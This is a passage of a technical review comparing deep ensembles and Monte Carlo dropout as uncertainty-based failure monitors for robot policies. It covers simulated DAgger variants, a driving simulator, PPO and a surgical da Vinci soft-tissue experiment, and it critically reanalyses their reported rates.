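The ensemble separated familiar from unfamiliar samples almost perfectly, while dropout did little better than chance. But the dropout rate was only 0.001, which the researchers name as the likely cause of the poor result. They chose it because higher rates made the predictions less accurate. At that rate, a pass through a layer of 256 units drops no units about 77% of the time, so most passes would be identical and the spread would depend on the few that happened to drop a unit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well dropout at 0.1 or 0.2 would separate the samples.

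Neither method was clearly the best choice. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on the same three tests and ran faster than the ensemble.

The ensemble also lost most of its advantage when Ebert and colleagues added a second network that predicts how the flow develops over time. Its AUROC fell to 0.541, 0.574 and 0.720. The researchers had trained all the second-stage networks on the output of one first-stage network and then paired them with other first-stage networks, so the members disagreed even on familiar data. They expect training each pair together to largely solve the problem. Robot policies often have an image encoder and a separate network that generates actions, and an ensemble that combined these parts from different training runs could have the same problem.

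## Simulated comparisons of ensembles and dropout in robot control

The fluid-flow tests measured how well each method recognises unfamiliar data. Predicting a robot's failures is harder, because the policy's actions determine what the cameras capture next, and an unfamiliar scene matters only if the task then fails. Simulation suits these tests because a policy can fail hundreds of times without damaging equipment. Most of the simulated studies date from 2017 to 2024. The studies of manipulation tasks each tested only dropout or only ensembles, while those that tested both methods used cars, walking figures, wheeled robots or toy problems.

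### Dropout as a trigger for recovery

In *Introspective Visuomotor Control*, Hung, Sun and colleagues (2021) used dropout to detect and correct failures of a simulated Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. The robot had to push a cube onto a target, pick up a cube and place it on a target, or pick up a stick and touch a target with its far end. For each task, the policy learned from 4,000 four-second scripted demonstrations.

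The policy processes the camera image and joint positions with a network that keeps a memory of earlier frames. One or two final layers with concrete dropout then produce a gripper movement. At every step, the policy samples 50 movements from these layers, and the robot executes their average.

The failure score is the spread of the samples, with one correction. The gripper slows down as it approaches an object, and small movements have a small variance even when the samples point in different directions. The researchers therefore split each sampled displacement u into its length and its direction:

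X = [λ‖u‖, (1 − λ) u/‖u‖]

The constant λ sets how much length counts relative to direction, and the score is the sum of the variances of the four components of X. Two samples of 1 mm in opposite directions now count as strong disagreement.

The monitor adds up the scores over 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, and starts a recovery when the sum passes a threshold. To choose the threshold, Hung and colleagues assumed that a rollout succeeds at the policy's average rate r after a recovery. They then maximised

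(rollouts above the threshold) × r − (successes among those rollouts)

If r is 60% and a threshold flags 30 rollouts, 10 of which would have succeeded anyway, the expected gain is 30 × 0.6 − 10 = 8 successes.

In a recovery, the robot first returns its gripper to the position with the lowest uncertainty in the last 20 steps and restores the policy's memory from that step. It then needs to choose actions that lead to familiar situations, but the dropout score measures uncertainty only in the current one. The researchers therefore trained a small second network, the uncertainty foresight model, on 2,000 rollouts to predict the next step's uncertainty from the current image features and a candidate action. For up to 25 steps, the robot samples several actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted uncertainty. Because the robot often became uncertain again in the same place, the minimum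 wait between recoveries doubles each time.

The table gives success rates over 100 test scenes per task, for the version with two final layers.

| Controller | Pushing | Pick and place | Pick and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without dropout | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Dropout policy, no recovery | 53% | 69% | 79% |
| Recovery by random movement | 60% | 74% | 82% |
| Recovery from a random new position | 58% | 76% | 83% |
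| Recovery towards low uncertainty | 62% | 82% | 85% |

The paper's headline gains of 12, 22 and 15 points compare the last row with the first. But the dropout policy did better even without recovery, so recovery added only 9, 13 and 6 points. Recovery by random movement added 7, 5 and 3. The standard errors are about four to five points, so the foresight model's advantage over random movement is uncertain. All three recoveries used the same alarm, and there was no condition in which the robot recovered at random times, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the alarm's timing rather than from having a second try.

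A further 800 rollouts provide better evidence for the alarm. Hung and colleagues sorted them into ten groups by their highest uncertainty, and success rates fell as uncertainty rose. In the pushing task, however, many of the middle groups had success rates close to the average, so the best threshold was high and few rollouts triggered a recovery. The researchers report neither a false alarm rate nor a miss rate, and they did not test an ensemble. Sampling raised the computing time per step from about 0.03 to 0.1 seconds, which is longer than the 0.04 seconds per step in the demonstrations.

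### Policies that ask for help

Other researchers used uncertainty to decide when a policy should hand control to an expert. Their methods are variants of DAgger, which addresses compounding errors. An untrained policy can do damage, so these variants let it act only where it seems reliable.

*DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) samples several actions from the policy with dropout switched on and calculates the share that lie within a distance τ of the expert's action. If the share is at least p, it executes the average of the sampled actions. Otherwise, it executes the expert's action. Suppose p is 0.6 and the average of ten samples matches the expert's action exactly, but only four samples lie within τ of it. DropoutDAgger would execute the expert's action, whereas a rule that compared only the average with the expert's action would let the policy act.

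They tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, and on a simulated car that had to leave a room using noisy distance measurements. During training, the policy and the expert together performed as well as the expert alone. On HalfCheetah, the policy still learned about as fast as it did under other versions of DAgger, and in the car task it learned better than under any of them.

DropoutDAgger needs the expert's action at every step, so it can't warn of failure when a robot works alone. A year later, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with an ensemble and split the rule into two conditions. The policy acts only if

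‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

Here ā is the ensemble's average action, a* the expert's action, and σ² the variance among the members. The second condition, which they call the doubt rule, does not involve the expert. In a pendulum simulation with ten networks, they adjusted the thresholds so that each condition alone let the policy act in the same number of states. The states allowed by the doubt rule were close to the expert's data, while those allowed by the first condition were scattered and included dangerous ones where the policy matched the expert by chance. On HalfCheetah, with five networks, the doubt rule produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training.

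In an appendix, Menda and colleagues compared the two methods directly by fitting a wavy curve to eight noise-free points with a ten-network ensemble and with a dropout network that switched off 25% of its units. After they scaled the spreads to the same total, the ensemble's looked more like that of a Gaussian process, which served as the reference. The ensemble also needed only 300 passes through the data, compared with 2,400 for dropout. This is weak evidence because they judged the similarity by eye, on one function and at one dropout rate. But later work kept the ensemble version, and *CubeDAgger* (2025) uses it as the baseline to improve on.

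EnsembleDAgger assumes that familiar states are safe. Its designers acknowledged that this fails at bottlenecks, where even the expert has to pass close to failure. For example, every demonstration of threading a ring over a cylinder includes the moment of alignment. An ensemble may agree on the action there, yet a small error can jam the ring. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore add a second signal. The robot asks for help if either of these passes its threshold:

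- **Novelty:** the variance of the actions across an ensemble, averaged over the components of the action.
- **Risk:** one minus a learned estimate of the probability that the policy will reach the goal from the current state, with later successes counting for less.

A person sets how often the robot may ask for help, here about 1% of steps for each signal, and the method computes the thresholds from scores in states the robot has already visited. The simulated experiments used the ring task and started from 30 demonstrations. They also included policies trained with each signal removed. The last column counts only successful rollouts.

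| Who or what triggers help | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions per rollout with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 21.3 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 9.8 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 2.5 |
| A person watching throughout | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 17.1 |

The first column of results measures how much the policy learned from help during training, and combining the two signals was clearly best. The second column is closer to a test of how well the signals warn of failure. The policies trained with a single signal performed equally well without help, but ensemble disagreement triggered help in time for 90% success, and the risk estimate for only 60%. Adding the risk estimate to ensemble disagreement gained two more successes in 20, too few to show an improvement on this second measure, and more than doubled the human effort.

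Hoque and colleagues also trained a physical da Vinci surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. It succeeded on its own in 12 of 15 attempts and with help in all 15, while plain behaviour cloning never succeeded. They did not test novelty without risk on this robot, so the ensemble's separate contribution is unknown.

### Warning of failures in a driving simulator

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) made the most extensive direct comparison on actual failures, in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. Their simulated car used DAVE-2, a network that learns to steer from camera images by imitating a human driver. They trained it in sunny weather and collected 265 failures, in which the car left the road. Some happened in darkness or extreme weather, others in milder rain, fog or snow, and the rest in sunshine with deliberately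 defective networks. They varied the dropout rate from 0.05 to 0.35, the number of dropout samples from 2 to 128, and the size of the ensemble from 2 to 120.

The table averages the three sources of failure. A correct alarm is one that precedes an actual failure.

| Method | Failures caught 1, 2 and 3 s ahead | Share of alarms that were correct 1, 2 and 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 samples | 98%, 95%, 83% | 39%, 38%, 34% |
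| Ensemble of 5 | 100%, 97%, 84% | 81%, 81%, 71% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100%, 98%, 88% | 81%, 81%, 77% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100%, 99%, 84% | 100%, 100%, 89% |

Dropout caught almost as many failures as the ensembles, and caught them as early, but it gave false alarms much more often. Averaged over the three intervals, 63% of its alarms were false, compared with 22% for the five-network ensemble. Earlier work with this simulator suggests that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 miles per hour.

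Part of the gap may come from the thresholds. Grewal and colleagues used the best threshold for each method, which was meant to give false alarms in 1% of normal driving for dropout and 0.1% for the ensembles. A stricter threshold would have reduced dropout's false alarms, but worsened its overall score, which gives missed failures more weight. They also chose the best settings using the same failures they report, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

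The size of the advantage varied with the cause of failure. When the network was defective, dropout caught 95% of failures on average, as many as the ensemble of 10 and slightly more than the ensemble of 5. In extreme weather, more than half of the alarms from each small ensemble were false, and only the ensemble of 50 raised no false alarms.

Dropout worked best at a rate of 0.05, the lowest tested, and going from 32 to 128 samples didn't help. At rates above 0.4, the car could not complete a lap. The five-network ensemble was also faster, at 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 13.6 for 32 dropout samples. However, Grewal and colleagues ran everything on an ordinary processor and put dropout between all the layers instead of only the last ones, so every sample needed a nearly complete pass through the network.

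### When ensemble members learn different behaviour

An ensemble did much worse in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. PPO updates the policy using only experience from its current version. The researchers compared dropout, ensembles of four networks and Masksembles, which uses a small fixed set of overlapping dropout masks. They created unfamiliar states by changing the gravity, the friction or the dimensions of simulated bodies. In the table, AUROC measures how well disagreement over actions separates these states from familiar ones, and reward is a percentage of ordinary PPO's reward.

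| Simulated body | Dropout: AUROC | Dropout: reward | Ensemble: AUROC | Ensemble: reward | Masksembles: AUROC | Masksembles: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.37 | 66% | 0.82 | 23% | 0.73 | 87% |
| Ant | 0.43 | 48% | 0.53 | 19% | 0.84 | 94% |
| Walker | 0.68 | 22% | 0.98 | 4% | 0.70 | 79% |
| Swimmer | 0.62 | 44% | 0.83 | 15% | 0.85 | 85% |

The ensemble's AUROC was higher than dropout's on all four simulated robots, but the ensemble's policies had barely learned to move. The researchers attribute its 0.98 on Walker to a collapsed policy, whose behaviour varied so little that any change stood out. In four Atari games, where the unfamiliar states were later levels, the ensemble scored between 0.40 and 0.51 and dropout between 0.60 and 0.91.

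The members of this ensemble pooled their experience, so each learned mostly from data the others had collected, which works poorly with PPO. Training them separately created a different problem. On Swimmer, a single member chosen at random earned an average reward of 171, but averaging the members' actions earned only 0.4. Each member had learned a different way to swim, and the averaged actions, like the middle path in the T-shaped block task, matched none of them.

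Bykovets and colleagues point out that this weakness is largely specific to PPO. In behavioral cloning, by contrast, all ensemble members learn from the same demonstrations. Ensembles also do well in reinforcement learning that reuses old experience. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) used uncertainty to guide the training itself. A ten-member ensemble scored 0.832 for learning efficiency and took 2.6 hours, while dropout scored 0.600 and took 20.3 hours because each estimate needed 1,000 passes. Both eventually reached the expert's level.

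### Accuracy near and far from the training data

Ataei and Dhiman (2024), in *DADEE*, examined where each method's estimates are accurate. They trained small networks on a noisy curve with gaps in the data and measured calibration error, the difference between the share of outcomes that fall inside a predicted range and the share that should.

| Method | Error near the training data | Error away from it |
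|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.544 | 0.474 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.285 | 0.510 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.491 | 0.196 |
| Network trained to predict errors | 0.067 | 0.238 |
| DADEE | 0.066 | 0.080 |

An anchored ensemble pulls each member towards its own random set of weights during training, which keeps the members different where data are missing. DADEE adds the ensemble's variance to the output of a network that predicts the size of the errors.

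Ataei and Dhiman conclude that methods based on the variance between models are accurate only away from the training data. Near the data, the models' predictions get closer together as examples accumulate, while the noise stays the same. Their table shows accuracy away from the data only for the anchored ensemble, since the plain ensemble and dropout were poorly calibrated in both regions. The poor results near the data matter less for a failure monitor, which should ignore harmless noise.

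Dropout's uncertainty also jumped when the input changed only slightly, because each estimate used new random masks and, in this test, only five of them. Such jumps can make the uncertainty cross an alarm threshold by chance. Using the same masks for every estimate made the uncertainty steadier.

They then simulated a wheeled Husky robot that circled a couch while learning how it moves in response to commands. The controller kept the robot farther from obstacles when the predicted motion was more uncertain. Without any uncertainty estimate, the robot broke a safety limit in 24.2% of the steps in which one was active. At the strictest setting, the rate was 3.7% with dropout, 0.4% with the anchored ensemble and 0.3% with DADEE. Ataei and Dhiman did not report a rate for a plain deep ensemble, so this result favours a modified ensemble over dropout.

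### Comparisons since 2025

Few studies have directly compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout on manipulation policies. The clearest recent example is *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, which tests both methods on a surgical robot. Other recent work covers part of the question.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compares rules for when a robot should act and when it should defer, but its networks classify scenes instead of controlling an arm. On Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos, a three-network ensemble had an AUROC of 0.673 and dropout had 0.647. The choice between them made little practical difference, because both methods led to the same decision as the entropy of a single network's output probabilities in at least 98% of cases.

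Many manipulation policies don't offer that low-compute alternative. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that policies based on regression or flow matching do not output explicit probabilities. Dropout and ensembles are also hard to apply to vision-language-action models, so Lee and Har estimate uncertainty by making small random changes to one policy's weights. They compare their method with four other scores, but not with dropout or a deep ensemble.

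*SAFE-CHEM* (2026) measures the success rates of ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 15 policies on simulated laboratory tasks, without a dropout baseline. Success rates were highest with about ten members, and success on inserting a vial fell significantly with 15. Disagreement among members peaked during the grasp in tasks that involved lifting or moving an object, but near the end of the insertion task, when the vial has to line up precisely.

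### From driving to contact-rich manipulation

Some of the driving result should carry over to robot arms. DAVE-2 and a cloned manipulation policy both learn from camera images and human actions, and both can drift into states the demonstrator never visited. Snow on the road, like a change of lighting or background in a workshop, is visible before anything goes wrong. A small ensemble may well raise fewer false alarms than dropout on a robot arm too when the lighting or background changes.

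The seconds of warning seen in driving are less likely to transfer to manipulation. A car that leaves the road usually drifts towards the edge first, and each new image can reveal the drift. A grasp can fail as soon as the fingers touch an object, for reasons such as low friction that no earlier image showed. Dropout was better calibrated in crash simulations, but Chavare restricts that conclusion to smooth problems with few design variables. Contact makes motion change abruptly, which limits what one can infer from those simulations about manipulation.

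Thresholds are also harder to transfer. Lane keeping changes little over a lap, so one level of normal uncertainty can serve throughout. A manipulation task has distinct phases, and the peaks in *SAFE-CHEM* suggest that a threshold low enough to detect problems during the approach could raise false alarms at every insertion.

The output also differs. DAVE-2 predicts a single steering angle, which usually has one sensible value on an empty track. A robot arm may have several good grasps, so disagreement between predictions can reflect a harmless choice among them.

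A late alarm may also be less useful for a robot arm than for a car. A car that is still on the road can brake, but stopping an arm does not free a jammed ring or recover a dropped vial. Hung and colleagues note that returning the gripper to an earlier position doesn't restore the scene if the object has moved.

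## The surgical robot experiment

Surgeons often have to pull soft tissue aside or hold it in a particular shape. A robot that learns to do this in simulation will meet tissue whose shape or stiffness differs from its training data, and a wrong pull can injure the patient. Jordan Thompson and colleagues at the University of Utah tried both a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout on a physical surgical robot for *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, released in January 2025. They concluded that ensembles "provide a stronger signal of future task success or failure". Their trials show that ensemble disagreement can warn of failures, but they include no measurement of how well dropout does.

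### The policy and the trials

The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a laboratory version of a surgical robot whose arms a person can also steer from a console. Its policy was DeformerNet, which Thach, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *DeformerNet*, designed to bring soft objects into a chosen shape. The network has three inputs:

- a point cloud of the object's current surface, meaning a set of points in space from a depth camera
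- a point cloud of the goal shape
- the place where the gripper holds the object

The network outputs one movement of the gripper, consisting of a displacement and a rotation. It first reduces each point cloud to 1,024 points and summarises it in 256 numbers. Three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units then turn the two summaries into the movement. The robot executes the movement, captures the new shape and runs the network again, until the predicted movement is close to zero. In the simulations of Thach and colleagues, the one-armed version needed 1.4 to 1.9 movements on average.

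DeformerNet learns by self-supervision. A simulated gripper pulls the object in a random direction, the resulting shape becomes the goal, and the network learns to predict the movement that produced it. Thompson and colleagues used 11,566 such examples for training and 1,285 for testing, all with a simulated soft box, so the policy had not been trained on real tissue before the trials.

Their ensemble had five networks with different initial weights, and the robot executed the average of the five predictions. For dropout, they trained versions that switched off 25%, 50% or 75% of the units in the last layer, and they averaged 100 samples for each prediction.

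Before each trial, an operator steered the robot to pull a piece of chicken or beef into a goal shape, recorded the shape and put the tissue back. The policy then had to reproduce that shape. A trial ended when the predicted displacement fell below 0.001, presumably in metres (1 mm). The researchers then compared the final shape with the goal, but they give no numerical cut-off for a match.

| Policy | Type of trial | Successes |
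|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Familiar | 20 of 20 |
| Dropout | Familiar | 0 of 10 |
| Ensemble | Unfamiliar | 1 of 15 |

In the familiar trials, the robot held chicken at a good grasp point and could reach the goal with one kind of manipulation. The unfamiliar trials involved poor grasp points, odd tissue shapes, or goals such as a fold, which requires lifting an edge and then laying it down elsewhere. The one success among these was with an odd shape.

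These results show why the policy needs a monitor. Anyone who knew which trials were unfamiliar could have predicted 34 of the 35 outcomes correctly just by expecting failure on those trials and success on the rest.

### A drop in variance after the first movement

To find a useful failure score, the researchers ran the ensemble on chicken 30 times, in a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trials. They computed the variance of the five predictions at each step, separately for position and rotation. The raw variance hardly distinguished successes from failures. The change in variance at the first step did so much better:

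u(1) = (variance at step 1) − (variance at step 0)

Both variances tended to fall more in successful trials than in failed ones. The researchers measured how far apart the two groups were using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their score distributions.

| Score | Position | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw variance | 0.357 | 0.507 |
| Change in variance at the first step | 3.107 | 4.078 |

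KL divergence is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit, so a value of 3.107 is hard to interpret by itself. If the scores of successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width, a divergence of 0.357 would mean that their centres were 0.8 standard deviations apart, giving an AUROC of about 0.72. At a divergence of 3.107, they would be 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC would be about 0.96.

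However, the raw variances come from the whole of each trial, while the changes in variance come only from the first step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using changes instead of raw values. Raw variance at the first step might have separated the outcomes better than raw variance over the whole trial, but the paper does not report it. The estimate for the change also rests on only 30 values, one per trial.

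The paper doesn't explain why the change in variance works better than the raw variance. The change may measure progress, though this is conjecture. At every step, the networks predict the movement that remains. Their predictions can differ more when that movement is large, so the raw variance may be high at the start of a successful trial, when the goal is still distant. The variance would then fall if the first movement brought the tissue close to its goal, and stay high if the tissue slid or folded the wrong way.

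If so, a monitor might not need an ensemble. It could measure how much the first movement reduced the distance between the current shape and the goal. Thach and colleagues already used such a distance, which adds up the squared gaps between each point in one cloud and the nearest point in the other. Thompson and colleagues did not report a comparison with such a score.

### What the thresholds mean

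The researchers used the 30 trials to choose thresholds of −0.310 for the change in position variance and −0.487 for the change in rotation variance. The robot calls a person when the change is above the threshold, which means the variance has not fallen enough. If position variance falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the change is −0.5 and the robot continues. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the change is −0.2 and the robot calls a person, even though the networks' predictions differ less than before.

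Taken literally, this rule raises an alarm in every trial in which the five networks agree closely from the start. A variance can't be negative, so one that starts at 0.25 can't fall by 0.310.

The thresholds would also be hard to reuse elsewhere because the paper does not give their units. They are very unlikely to be in square metres for position, since a variance of 0.310 m² would mean that the predictions typically lay more than half a metre from their average. The researchers may have used smaller units or rescaled the values.

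The alarm also can't come before the robot has moved, because the score requires predictions from before and after the first movement. In the simulations of Thach and colleagues, the robot often moved only once.

### Forty trials with a person on call

With the thresholds fixed, the researchers ran 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef. The table shows the results for the position threshold, with chicken first in each sum.

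| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fails if left alone | 10 + 9 = 19 hits | 1 + 1 = 2 misses |
| Robot succeeds if left alone | 3 + 1 = 4 false alarms | 6 + 9 = 15 correct silences |

The reported rates follow from these counts. The monitor was right in 19 + 15 = 34 of 40 trials, an accuracy of 85%. It missed 2 of the 21 failures (9.5%) and raised false alarms in 4 of the 19 successful trials (21.1%). The balanced accuracy, which the paper does not give, is also 85%, because failures and successes were almost equally common.

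The researchers also tested the rotation threshold, and a combined rule that in effect raised an alarm if either threshold did.

| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 | 15 | 85% |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 | 11 | 75% |
| Either | 20 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 75% |

The results for all three rules include 21 failures and 19 successes, which suggests that the researchers scored the same 40 trials three times. Rotation had the higher KL divergence in the first 30 trials but made ten errors in these 40, compared with six for position. The divergence was therefore a poor guide to which score would work better in new trials.

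Which rule is better depends on how likely a false alarm is to cause a failure. Thompson and colleagues argue that a needless call can do so by distracting the surgeon from another patient or robot. If q is the probability of this, the expected number of failures is the number of misses plus q times the number of false alarms, which is 2 + 4q for the position rule and 1 + 9q for the combined rule. The combined rule therefore gives fewer expected failures only if q is below 0.2.

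### What the 95% success rate counts

The paper's main result is a 95% success rate for the system, including human help, compared with 47.5% for DeformerNet without the monitor. After an alarm, a person steered the robot for the rest of the task, and the trial counted as a success if the tissue reached its goal. With the position threshold, the robot completed 15 of the 38 successful trials alone, and a person completed the other 23. The robot would have succeeded without help in four of those 23.

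The policy could complete 19 of the 40 tasks with or without the monitor. The gain of 47.5 percentage points came from the 19 failures that a person prevented. A monitor that called for help in every trial would have had a 100% success rate if the person always succeeded.

A better baseline is a monitor that calls a person in the same number of trials, chosen at random. With calls in 23 of 40 trials, it would catch about 12 of the 21 failures on average, for a system success rate of about 78%. The difference between 78% and 95% is a fairer measure of how much the ensemble's warnings helped.

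The paper reports that the position threshold still allowed autonomous manipulation in about 78.9% of trials, but this is 15 of the 19 trials that needed no help. Of all 40 trials, 17 (42.5%) ran without a request for help, and two of those failed. With the rotation threshold, the system success rate was also 95%, but only 13 trials ran without a request.

### Beef and a second arm

The beef trials tested whether thresholds from one kind of tissue work on another. Without recalibration, the position threshold was right in 18 of 20 beef trials, compared with 16 of 20 on chicken, and the rotation threshold was right in 17, compared with 13. The combined rule caught all ten failures on beef but raised three false alarms. The warnings did not get noticeably worse on the new tissue, but differences of two to four trials are too small to show that they improved.

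The two-arm test gave less consistent results. A person steered the left arm throughout, while the ensemble controlled the right arm and could request that the person take over. Only one of the ten trials needed an intervention. The position threshold triggered a request in that trial but also triggered six unnecessary ones in the other nine, a false alarm rate of 67%. The rotation threshold, which had performed worse than the position threshold in the one-arm test, triggered only one request, in the trial that needed it.

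Both thresholds therefore gave a system success rate of 100%, but the policy would have succeeded in nine of the ten trials without any monitor. The researchers conclude that the rotation threshold transferred to the new task and that the position threshold would need recalibration. The first conclusion rests on one failure. The rule, taken literally, could explain the needless requests if disagreements about position started smaller in the two-arm task and so had less room to fall, but the paper does not report the starting variances.

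### No warning rates for dropout

The evidence that ensembles warn better than dropout consists of the ten familiar trials in which the dropout policy failed. Thompson and colleagues inferred that sampling with dropout severely harms DeformerNet, and they used only the ensemble in all later experiments. They report no miss rate, false alarm rate or KL divergence for dropout.

The dropout policy failed in all ten trials, so they could not have provided a false alarm rate, which requires successful rollouts, or an AUROC, which requires both successes and failures. If the policy's uncertainty score had been high in every trial, it would have correctly predicted all ten failures, but the trials would not have shown whether it would also be high in a successful rollout.

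In the trials, the robot could not act on the averaged output of this network with dropout switched on at the rates tested. Whether the spread of that output distinguishes successes from failures is a separate question, which the trials leave open.

A less accurate network can still give better-calibrated uncertainty, as dropout did in Chavare's crash simulations. However, better calibration does not by itself mean better warnings.

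Later work on surgical robots has not filled the gap. A revised version of *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, from August 2025, still gives no warning rates for dropout. A follow-up, *Agreement Volatility* (Thompson, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), proposed a new score that indicates both when the robot should hand over control and when it can resume. The score reduced reliance on human help by 10% compared with a baseline that used variance alone. That comparison tests ways of building a score from uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether ensembles or dropout estimate uncertainty better.

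In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) also chose an ensemble. They trained several diffusion policies to insert a needle in a surgical simulator, and their system returns control to the surgeon when the policies disagree too much. A separate safety filter keeps the commanded movement within set limits even if this check fails. To justify choosing an ensemble, they cite general findings that ensembles are better calibrated than other methods.

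### Why the dropout policy may have failed

Thompson and colleagues do not investigate why the dropout policy failed, so the explanations below are conjecture.

The dropout rates may have been too high. If the researchers applied dropout to the 64 units before the output, a rate of 75% would leave only 16 active on average. The driving study by Grewal and colleagues found the best results at 5%, far below the rates tried here. *Uncertainty Tube Visualization of Particle Trajectories* (2025) also notes that adding dropout lowers prediction quality.

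But high dropout rates don't always hurt performance. *Autonomous Uncertainty Quantification for Computational Point-of-care Sensors* (2025) used dropout to flag unreliable results from a Lyme disease test. Performance varied little between rates of 1% and 50%, although the researchers recommend at most 20%. On Hung and colleagues' simulated Fetch robot, policies with learned dropout rates in their final layers did slightly better than policies without dropout, so dropout near the output is not enough by itself to ruin a manipulation policy.

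Another possible explanation is the rule for ending a trial. When the tissue reaches its goal, the predicted displacement should be zero, but the units that produce it may still be active, with contributions that cancel out. Suppose four units contribute 8, 6, −8 and −6 mm in one direction. At a dropout rate of 50%, the last-layer formula gives a variance of 64 + 36 + 64 + 36 = 200 mm², or a standard deviation of about 14 mm. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 1.4 mm, still more than the 1 mm at which the trial would end. The gripper could then keep moving at random around the goal.

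Running the same dropout-trained networks with dropout switched off would help decide between these explanations. The damage would come from the sampling if the networks then succeeded, and from the training if they still failed. The paper does not report any such trials, or which of the three dropout rates the ten failed trials used.

### What a fair test needs

Most importantly, a fair test needs one policy that acts while both methods only compute scores. The robot then produces the same rollouts, with the same successes and failures, for both. A suitable procedure would be:

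1. Choose the acting policy and run it without random dropout.
2. At every step, pass the same point clouds to the ensemble and to the dropout network, without letting either score affect the movement.
3. Let every rollout finish, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Choose each method's settings and threshold on one set of rollouts, at the same false alarm rate, and compare the miss rates on another.

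If Thompson and colleagues kept the point clouds from their trials, they could do most of this without using the robot again, by running the dropout network on the recorded shapes.

The choice of acting policy can still favour one method. If the ensemble acts, its disagreement measures the uncertainty of the policy controlling the robot, while the dropout spread measures the uncertainty of a different network, which may perform poorly in other situations. To avoid this, an experimenter could train five networks with mild dropout and let one of them control the robot with dropout off. The two scores would be the disagreement among the five networks and the spread of the acting network's dropout samples. Repeating the test with each network acting would show whether the result depended on which one was chosen.

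Both methods should also be able to use the change in variance, since the raw variance was a weak signal even for the ensemble. This puts dropout at a disadvantage if it draws new random masks at every step. With 100 samples from a normal distribution, an estimate of variance has a standard error of about 14%. If the true variance falls from 1.0 to 0.7, the measured change would be −0.3 with a standard error of about 0.17, and a threshold on the change would misclassify many successful rollouts. Using the same masks at both steps should remove much of this noise, as it did in the tests by Ataei and Dhiman. An ensemble doesn't have this problem because its members stay the same.

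The dropout rates should include low ones, such as 5%, 10% and 20%, or the network should learn the rate. The rollouts should include failures in familiar conditions and successes in unfamiliar ones, since otherwise a good result might mean only that a method recognises unfamiliar tissue. The number of trials should be large enough to give usefully narrow confidence intervals.

Separating the two roles is practical. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) did so for a sensor that uses optical fibres to estimate forces on a surgical instrument. The researchers trained a dedicated network with 10% dropout, took 30 samples from it, and compared it with an ensemble of five independently trained networks only as a source of uncertainty estimates. They preferred a third option, a single network that also predicts the size of its own error. It needed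 one pass, compared with five for the ensemble and 30 for dropout, and its predicted uncertainty correlated strongly with the actual errors. A fair test on the surgical robot could include such a network as a baseline that takes little computation.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* likewise used the scores only to decide whether the robot should act. When the thresholds were set so that the robot acted on its own 40% of the time, dropout led to collision rates very similar to those of simple scores based on a single network's output probabilities, which DeformerNet does not provide.

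### A detector that watches the tissue

The most extensive recent test on the same type of robot takes a different approach. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, submitted in July and accepted in November, built a detector that compares what the camera captures with what normally follows the robot's actions. It uses a world model, which is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, and works as follows:

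1. An image network compresses each camera frame into a smaller set of numbers.
2. A flow-matching network receives the last four compressed frames and the next four commanded actions. From successful demonstrations alone, it learns which compressed frames normally follow four steps later.
3. When the actual frame arrives, the detector runs the flow backwards, from the compressed frame to the random noise that would have produced it.
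4. A normal frame leads back to typical noise, and an abnormal one to a point far from the centre of the noise distribution. The squared distance from the centre is the failure score.

The policies were versions of ACT, which predicts action chunks. In simulation, they picked up a needle and put a ring over a post. On a physical dVRK, they retracted artificial tissue and inserted a tube called a shunt. The evaluation covered 80 successful rollouts and 320 failed ones. The policies failed on their own in 90 of the 320, and the researchers provoked the other 230 failures, for example by opening the gripper, disturbing the tissue or covering the image with drops of blood. For each task, they set the alarm threshold at the highest score in 19 other successful rollouts.

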